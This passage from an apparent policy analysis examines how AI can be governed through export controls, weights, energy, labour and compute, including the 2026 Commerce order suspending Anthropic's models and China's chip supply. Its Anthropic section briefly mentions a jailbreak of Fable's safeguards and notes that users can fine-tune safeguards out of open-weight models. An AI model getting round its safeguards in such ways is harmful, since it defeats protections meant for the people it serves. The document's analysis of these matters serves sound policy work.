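Grouping weights with the inputs also hides how dangerous they can be. Hickey considers inputs the least threatening part of the process because a state still has to turn them into a working model. But someone who has the weights has skipped the longest and most expensive part of that work.

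### How export law treats software

Export law rarely reaches general learning methods. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, AI code and weights may count as "software" or as "technology". An exporter can work through the software tests in order:

1. Is the software on a control list? The lists describe some programs by their technical features.
2. If not, did someone "specially design or modify" it to develop, produce or use an item that is on a list? Software that gives a listed item a particular function, or lets it reach a particular level of performance, can meet this test.
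3. Is it already public? The rules generally exempt software in the public domain, and software that shops sell to anyone without restriction.
4. Who will receive it, and for what? Catch-all controls can apply to unlisted software, as they do to unlisted data.

The training program that the shop and the army share would probably not need a licence, because nobody designed it for a listed item and it is probably public anyway. If an arms maker modified a copy so that a listed missile could recognise its target, that copy could need a licence. The second test is harder to apply to cases in between, and SIPRI notes that some states read "specially designed" more strictly than others.

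If officials treat an algorithm as technology, they have to ask whether a listed item "requires" it to reach its controlled performance. SIPRI concludes that basic learning algorithms usually fail this test, even when the finished model is controlled, because the algorithms have so many other uses. The exemption for basic research would also normally let a university publish a new training method without a licence.

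The public-domain exemption is sensible, because it avoids requiring licences for things anyone can already download, but it also lets a developer remove an AI model from export controls by publishing it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that both the Wassenaar and European Union rules exclude software that is generally available to the public, and that it is unclear how they would classify general-purpose AI.

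Listing a particular kind of AI by name is one way round the "specially designed" test. SIPRI suggests doing this for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. The United States had already tried it with software for analysing satellite imagery.

### The 2020 control on imagery software

On 6 January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to export certain imagery software to any country except Canada. This was the first US "emerging technology" control, according to White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First "Emerging Technology" Control*.

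The rule covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model common in image recognition, to analyse satellite and similar imagery. As Federal Register's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) sets out, the software also had to do all of the following:

- let the user pick out examples of an object, and counterexamples, through a graphical interface
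- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the examples
- train the network on them
- find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern

The rule defined the software by its function, regardless of who would use it or whether the objects it identified were military, and listed vehicles and houses as examples of objects. A program with all four features would have needed a licence whether its buyer wanted to find flooded houses or missile launchers. Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, point out that the rule also covered some software for autonomous vehicles.

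The definition was also easy to design around. It would not have covered a launcher detector that lacked a graphical interface or used a different type of network. BIS could have closed these gaps with a broader definition, but that would have covered far more civilian software.

BIS had put the software in a temporary category, where a control lasts one year. BIS can extend the control twice if the US government proposes a shared control to other countries. The government proposed one to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited talks in 2021 left too little time to discuss the proposal. BIS therefore renewed the control in January 2021 and again a year later, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains.

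In January 2022 BIS was preparing to make the control permanent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022). The second renewal ran until 6 January 2023, when the software would come off the list unless officials renewed the control again or moved the software to a permanent entry. Two years after it began, the control was still unilateral, so it restrained American exporters while their competitors abroad faced no matching rule.

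### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added the first control-list entry for model weights, 4E091. The entry covered only the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. It excluded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

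This line was based on capability, measured by training compute. A closed model was exempt if its training used fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* observes that this let the threshold rise as developers published larger models. Developers could compare their models with the published ones, rely on technical opinions from two government bodies, or ask BIS to decide.

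Suppose the most advanced open model had taken three units of compute to train, and a company's closed model had taken two. The company could have exported the closed weights freely. If a foreign developer then published a model that took five units, American companies could have exported any closed model that took less than five.

The moving threshold exempted models that offered little beyond what was already public. But it relied on compute, which is only a rough measure of ability. A well-trained small model can outperform a larger published one, and some models are unusually good at one dangerous task. The entry also did not try to separate civilian from military use, so it would have treated a medical model and a targeting model of the same size alike.

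The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the entry for weights. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the bureau had never enforced the rule. The episode therefore doesn't show whether a control on weights would work.

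### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that this applied to every location outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

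According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and the company had to disable both models for every customer because it could not block only foreign users at short notice.

Someone had found a "jailbreak" in Fable, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, and this worried the government. The two sides disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

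Commerce chose the models for their capability but restricted access by users' nationality. That restriction did not fit its stated concern well. One of the two legal grounds was a rule on military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce applied the rule to foreigners everywhere, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

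Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters, usually about particular customers who might be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable, went to court to overturn the order, which required the company's employees in Canada to have the same permission as a foreign intelligence officer.

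It was also unclear whether the law allowed Commerce to do this. Anthropic's users send prompts and get answers, but they never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers. For years BIS had advised that no export takes place when foreigners use software on a US server without being able to download it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

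Under US rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department could argue that giving access to a model amounts to release, because a rival can use that access to copy the model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak, because the same rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

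Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, in which individual answers count as technology if they contain information necessary for a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would better separate harmless from dangerous uses, because an answer that helps with a contract would not count. But it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

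On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back in use worldwide by the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

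S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

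### Hosted models and open weights

The Anthropic case is a partial counterexample to the view that algorithms and weights are beyond control. The government got two models withdrawn within hours, and two weeks later it let chosen organisations use them again. It could do this because the weights had stayed on servers run by one American company.

A company that hosts a model can also see some of how people use it. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards. A chip seller has no comparable record of what its customers do. The host, and a government that can compel it to share its records, may be able to tell civilian from military uses of the model fairly easily.

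Checking a model's usage logs is less useful between rival states. The United States cannot read the logs of a model that a Chinese ministry runs on its own servers, and China cannot read Anthropic's. Even Anthropic sees only what its users choose to show it. A foreign agency could open an account through a front company, or split a military task into questions that look ordinary. Identity checks would help more with front companies than with split tasks.

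Restricting access by user also becomes impossible once the weights are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without an account or a log of their use. Users can also fine-tune away its safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. If the jailbreak had been in an open-weight model, the Commerce Department could have ordered the developer to stop distributing it, but could not have switched off the copies already in use.

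By the end of 2026, published weights limited how far dangerous capabilities could be controlled in practice. In November, less than five months after Anthropic's models became available again, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. An American order to Anthropic could not have kept that level of hacking ability from anyone who had downloaded Kimi.

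Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in July that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Kimi's hacking ability supports their argument, but it does not show that open models will soon match every ability of closed ones. Restricting a closed model may still give defenders a few months, which could be enough to repair software before attackers have an equally good tool.

An authority that cannot recall a file of model weights may still be able to limit how widely people run the model. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model would need about 25 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold its weights. Compressing the weights reduces that number, and a state or a large company could easily get 25 chips. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once, would take far more chips.

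## Energy and labour

Hickey mentions energy and labour but does not list them as separate inputs to AI models, because energy goes with compute and labour goes with all three main inputs.

Energy can be counted as part of compute. Chips need power, and each type draws a roughly known amount, so listing both would count the same capacity twice. Labour is harder to place because its results are counted under other headings. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as people already had. Skilled people made the difference, but they produced an algorithm, so their contribution appears under that heading.

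This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but it does not settle whether an authority could control AI through the electricity supply or the workforce.

### From megawatts to operations

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the largest AI data centres in operation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), from a research group that tracks such sites, put its IT power at 946 megawatts (MW) in August 2026. IT power is the capacity that serves the computing equipment, leaving out the cooling. An analyst can turn it into chips and operations as follows:

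1. A company filing describes the site's first cluster as about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using about 210 MW. That is 1.91 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server.
2. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which brings the figure to 2.18 kilowatts.
3. Dividing 946 MW by 2.18 kilowatts gives roughly 430,000 chips. The filing's figures for the first three phases of the site add up to 440,000.
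4. Each chip can perform up to about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format that most leading training runs use. For 440,000 chips, that makes 2.2 × 10²¹.
5. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the monthly maximum is about 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations.

No real job reaches the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If a large training run achieved a third of the maximum, which is a reasonable assumption, the site would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations a month.

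On 27 November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, so the same arithmetic now gives a monthly maximum of about 7.6 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists the change as a revision, not as new construction. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked Colossus 2 second, behind an Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, and the revision alone moved it to first place.

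### Estimating a site from above

Most data centre owners do not publish such figures, so analysts start from pictures. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and a large AI data centre needs so much cooling equipment that some of it has to stand outside. From above, this equipment looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators usually stand in a line beside the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Together, these three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory.

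Epoch counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. It multiplies that by the number of units and allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

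The Omaha estimate was unusually accurate. A cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch had another figure to compare, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, although it had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the original Colossus 2 estimate, that gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW, which includes the revised figure.

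Larger mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. A second government might also struggle to repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

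Even a perfect power estimate leaves computing capacity uncertain, because some chips do much more work per watt than others. In November, Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from the equivalent of 97,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 53,000. It had revised its view of which chips were inside, but its power estimate barely changed.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
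|---|---|---|---|
| Google Fort Wayne | 173 | 383,000 | 2,210 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 270 |

Epoch estimates that the Google site gets about eight times as much computing per megawatt as the Wuhu site. An observer who knew only the power of each site would think they had nearly equal computing capacity.

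### Power and purpose

This method does not show what the computing is for. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use the site. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of the computing capacity at the older Colossus 1 nearby, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Such a contract can change who uses all the chips in a building without any change to the fans on its roof.

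Permits and company statements sometimes name a data centre's owner or tenant, but Epoch says that these arrangements are often secret. Outsiders cannot always tell which company is using an American data centre, so they will find it even harder to tell which ministry is using a Chinese one. Second-by-second readings of power use might give some clue to the type of job, but a satellite picture of cooling equipment cannot provide them.

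### Whether anyone could withhold electricity

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is only about 3% of the 33,600 TWh that the IEA expects the whole world to use (Down To Earth, *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*). The IEA also expects renewable generation to grow by about 1,000 TWh every year until then (*Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*), so one year's growth would be enough to cover all data centres' electricity use in 2030.

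Running Colossus 2's computing equipment at full power all year would take about 11 TWh, or 0.04% of world electricity consumption in 2025.

There is also no single fuel to embargo. The IEA projects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables about 70% in the European Union. A state that wants to power a few hundred thousand chips can divert electricity from other users, and it would presumably give a military programme high priority.

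A stronger argument for energy as a control point is that suppliers could refuse to sell power equipment or the materials it needs. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes long waits for grid connections and shortages of gas turbines, whose orders rose by 70% in 2025. Some power electronics depend on materials from a few producers, notably China. But turbines and transformers also keep hospitals and water pumps running, so refusing to sell them would harm civilians even more than refusing to sell AI chips.

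Inside its own borders a government has much more power. It can deny a site a grid connection or a permit, or order a utility to disconnect it. Developers look for ways around these controls too. SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch suggests may have been a way to get faster approval. Many developers in the United States now plan to generate power on site, though to make the supply reliable they have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site needs. A national government could block these workarounds. An outside state trying to restrain a rival has no comparable way to cut off a site's power, short of sabotage or attack.

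### Researchers, engineers and labellers

Labour covers at least three kinds of work. One is research, which produces new methods. Good researchers are scarce, and their output is the least tied to any particular purpose.

Engineers turn methods into working systems. Some keep thousands of chips running together, which is a general skill. Others fit a finished model to a particular machine, and their specialities are better evidence of whether a project is military. An organisation that recruits people who understand both neural networks and missile guidance probably has a military project.

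Data labellers mark up examples for a model to learn from, or grade its answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that this was a $5 billion market in 2023, with much of the work going to developing countries where wages are lower. Labellers are numerous and fairly easy to replace, so withholding them would achieve little. Yet they may know more about a model's purpose than the researcher who designed it, because someone has to tell them exactly what to mark. For example, a person who outlines missile launchers all day can guess that the customer is military without having access to the chips. A state would therefore normally give such work to people with security clearances.

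### Technical assistance and travel

Export law covers know-how in people's heads. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, controlled "technology" can be documents or technical assistance, such as training, consulting and working knowledge. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation separately requires a licence for some technical help with listed items if the provider knows the items are for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

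The US "deemed export" rule restricts sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the country, including by talking about it or letting them inspect equipment. It does not apply to permanent residents, and it covers only technology that needs an export licence, which most machine-learning know-how does not. An engineer therefore usually doesn't need a licence to explain to a foreign colleague how to recover a failed training run.

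Other US rules restrict the help Americans give rather than the information they share. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, even if they supply nothing on a control list. They also need one to support military-intelligence work in some countries. The chip rule is easier to apply because officials can identify a factory more readily than a model's eventual use.

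Governments have also restricted the movement of researchers. A US presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they had links to organisations supporting China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which companies, universities and the armed forces share technology. It used affiliation as a stand-in for purpose, so it could exclude someone whose own research had no military use. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear they would disclose confidential information.

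Restrictions on foreign researchers can delay the spread of know-how, but they can also send it to the country they are meant to slow down. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his US security clearance in 1950. The government then kept him from leaving for five years. After he returned to China, he led its missile programme. AI researchers who cannot get a visa today have many more employers to choose from, including some in the country the restrictions target. Researchers, unlike chips, can also train other people.

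### Hiring as a clue to purpose

People are in one respect easier to classify than hardware, because an engineer has an employer, a speciality and often a list of publications, while identical chips carry no sign of who bought them. The affiliations listed on the ChatBIT paper, for example, showed its link to the military.

Who employs the workers can be misleading evidence of whether a project is military. The disaster-relief dataset xBD, for example, had Pentagon contributors. Armed forces fund a good deal of basic research and humanitarian work, and large technology companies use the same staff to serve military and civilian customers. A military employer is therefore fair evidence of military interest, but job descriptions and specialities are better evidence of the particular task.

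Hiring records are much weaker evidence that a state has no military programme than that it has one. Secret projects do not have to advertise jobs, and researchers can leave an affiliation off a paper. The more openly foreign analysts rely on author lists, the more reason a government has to tell its scientists to leave their affiliations off. Hiring records can support a suspicion based on other evidence, but an inspector could not safely use them to rule out military use of a data centre.

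### When AI systems do the work

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, so part of the labour supply now comes from compute. At about 25 H100s per copy, 1% of Colossus 2 could run roughly 600 copies of a trillion-weight model, each working on many requests at once. This number is only a rough guide, because H100-equivalents measure speed rather than memory. A state with plenty of chips can make up for some of the engineers it lacks. Having few chips limits both the size of a state's training runs and the number of AI workers it can run.

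That makes chips more valuable as a control point for large programmes but less valuable for small ones. A military unit with a few dozen chips and a capable open-weight model could have the model write the fine-tuning code, sort the images and propose labels for a person to check. The unit would hire fewer specialists and place fewer revealing job advertisements, and fewer labellers would know what the data was for.

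AI agents also make controls on technical assistance somewhat less effective. These controls are designed for cases where a person with a nationality explains something to another person. An AI agent has no nationality, and anyone who runs its weights locally can ask it for help without a foreign adviser crossing a border.

Work that depends on secret data or physical weapons is less automated. People still have to supply classified radar recordings, fit the model to a missile and watch the test flight. They are harder to replace than programmers, and their jobs are much better evidence of what the model is for.

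## Why computing hardware can be counted and withheld

Engineers can change jobs, and anyone with a dataset or a file of weights can make another copy. A chip can be in only one place, and while one customer is using its full capacity nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues rest their case for governing AI through compute on four premises:

1. Compute is detectable. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips working together, in large buildings that use a great deal of power.
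2. It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
3. It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast they work.
4. It comes from a concentrated supply chain. At some steps only one company in the world can do the work.

They rate the other inputs, and finished models, on the same properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
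|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data is easier to withhold than algorithms, but owners lose control of either once they publish it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

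Sastry and colleagues assigned these ratings by judgement in early 2024. Events since then support some of the "high" ratings for compute better than others.

### Measuring a training run

A simple formula gives the compute needed to train a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more.

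Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days:

1. The run needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers, spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation it achieves 4 × 10¹⁴.
3. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.
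4. Dividing the first figure by the third gives about 7,700 chips.

An outside authority would more often start from the number of chips a rival is known to have and work out the largest model the rival could train with them in a given time. This is only an upper limit, because the rival may be using the chips for several smaller training runs or to answer customers' questions.

The main objection to this premise is that computing power has no single unit. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers needs only half as many chips. Many recent models also use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count towards N. A model with a trillion weights that uses 200 billion per token takes about as much compute to train as the one in the example, so someone who knew only its file size would overestimate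 the compute fivefold.

Comparing different makes of chip is harder still. The H100-equivalents that Epoch AI uses measure only how many operations a chip can perform per second. Nvidia's B300 performs nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as the Ascend 950, the 2026 flagship of the Chinese company Huawei. But the B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the better version of the Ascend, and the speed of moving data in and out of memory often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. Epoch projects that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, will produce about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 measured by operations per second, but 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth.

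These errors amount to a factor of two or three. An authority could still distinguish a laboratory with 500 chips from one with 100,000, but a tight limit on compute would be hard to enforce. A fixed limit would also go out of date as chips and training methods improved, so Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year.

### From lithography machine to finished chip

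An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer. A lithography machine projects patterns of light onto the wafer, and other machines etch those patterns into circuits. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines that use it. Developing these machines took decades and billions of dollars.

Chip factories buy these machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips, working from other companies' designs. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all the HBM produced outside China.

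Most of the available figures come from Sastry and colleagues and from Epoch AI. They are for different years, and not all of them are market shares:

| Step | Leading companies | How concentrated it is | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Only maker of EUV machines | Relies on older machines, probably until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of contract production at 10 nanometres and below in 2020 | SMIC, its leading factory company, fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
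| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nvidia alone takes roughly 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 | CXMT, its largest memory maker, is only beginning to make HBM in quantity |
| Chip design | Nvidia | About 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Huawei, about 0.9 million |
| Ownership of chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 | About 10% of AI compute since 2022, against 72% for the United States |

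The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The 52% for memory is an assumption in Epoch's model of Nvidia's production, not a count.

Chip design has become less concentrated since 2024, when Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in computing power. That is around a third of what Nvidia produces in an average quarter. But TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips, so competition in design has not loosened control further up the supply chain.

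Regulators can also restrict AI chips without restricting the chips in phones and cars, because AI chips are a tiny share of the total. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips overall.

However, concentration gives control only to particular governments. The Netherlands can stop ASML from shipping a machine. The United States can restrict Nvidia directly, but it needs leverage over Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies to control the rest of the chain. China could not use these companies to restrain an American military programme. Each use of the controls also gives the target another reason to build its own supply chain.

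### China's own chips

China has been building its own AI chip industry for years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Because each Nvidia chip is also much more powerful, Huawei's output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch's range. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also estimated 4% for 2026, using a deliberately high assumption of two million Huawei chips.

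SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has disputed that factory capacity limits Huawei's production. It calculated that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend processors a month, and conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year without EUV machines if it gave all of that capacity to Huawei.

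A processor is of little use without memory, however, and memory is where Epoch finds the shortage. Its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production breaks down by where the memory comes from:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
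| More recently smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up that supply in 2026. If so, restricting one component has done more to limit China's output than the lack of the best lithography machines. In September, Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

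The shortage may ease. Epoch calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Comparisons with Nvidia can obscure how much compute China already makes. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, which in theory is enough for more than 100 training runs like the one in the example at once. The real number would be lower because Huawei's software is less mature. The controls still limit how much AI work China can do in total, but a government can shield its armed forces from most of the shortage by giving them priority for chips. How much that matters depends on how much compute military systems need.

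Refusing to sell chips also has less effect on a buyer who is switching to other suppliers. Beijing has pressed Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 because of orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

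### Smuggled chips

Foreign chips also reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI compute in China but only 3% of the world's.

Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists have alleged to be diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

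The rough agreement is encouraging, but the first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but the true share could easily be 10% or 80%. The second method uses much of the same reporting as an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

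Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found only about 86,000.

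On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two cases. They charged Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese businessman, with using his companies to hide that orders for Super Micro servers were really for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Epoch had treated the cases as separate, so its list may count some chips twice.

According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that the group showed US inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China. They also allege that some customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missiles and radar. These allegations have not yet gone to trial.

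If the allegation about replicas is true, the scheme defeated both the ban and the inspectors' count. The inspectors had counted boxes, but to detect the replicas they would have needed to open the boxes, check serial numbers or require proof that the chips were working. Better inspections could fix these practical failures, at some cost, but the failures show that "high" excludability describes what an authority could achieve with effort, not what the United States has achieved so far.

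### Rented chips

A company can use a chip it does not possess by renting time on it over the internet. For most of the time since 2022, US law allowed Chinese companies to rent chips this way that they could not buy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train financial and scientific models. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a Japanese provider. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was to get about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*.

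A single rental can provide enough computing power to train a large model. A Blackwell chip does about two and a half times as much work as an H100, so by the formula, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips could complete the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in about four months, and ByteDance's 36,000 could do it in eight days. Tan reports an argument that individual rentals are too small to worry about, because INF Tech's chips could fine-tune a leading model but fall orders of magnitude short of what training a new one would take, but this holds only for the very largest runs.

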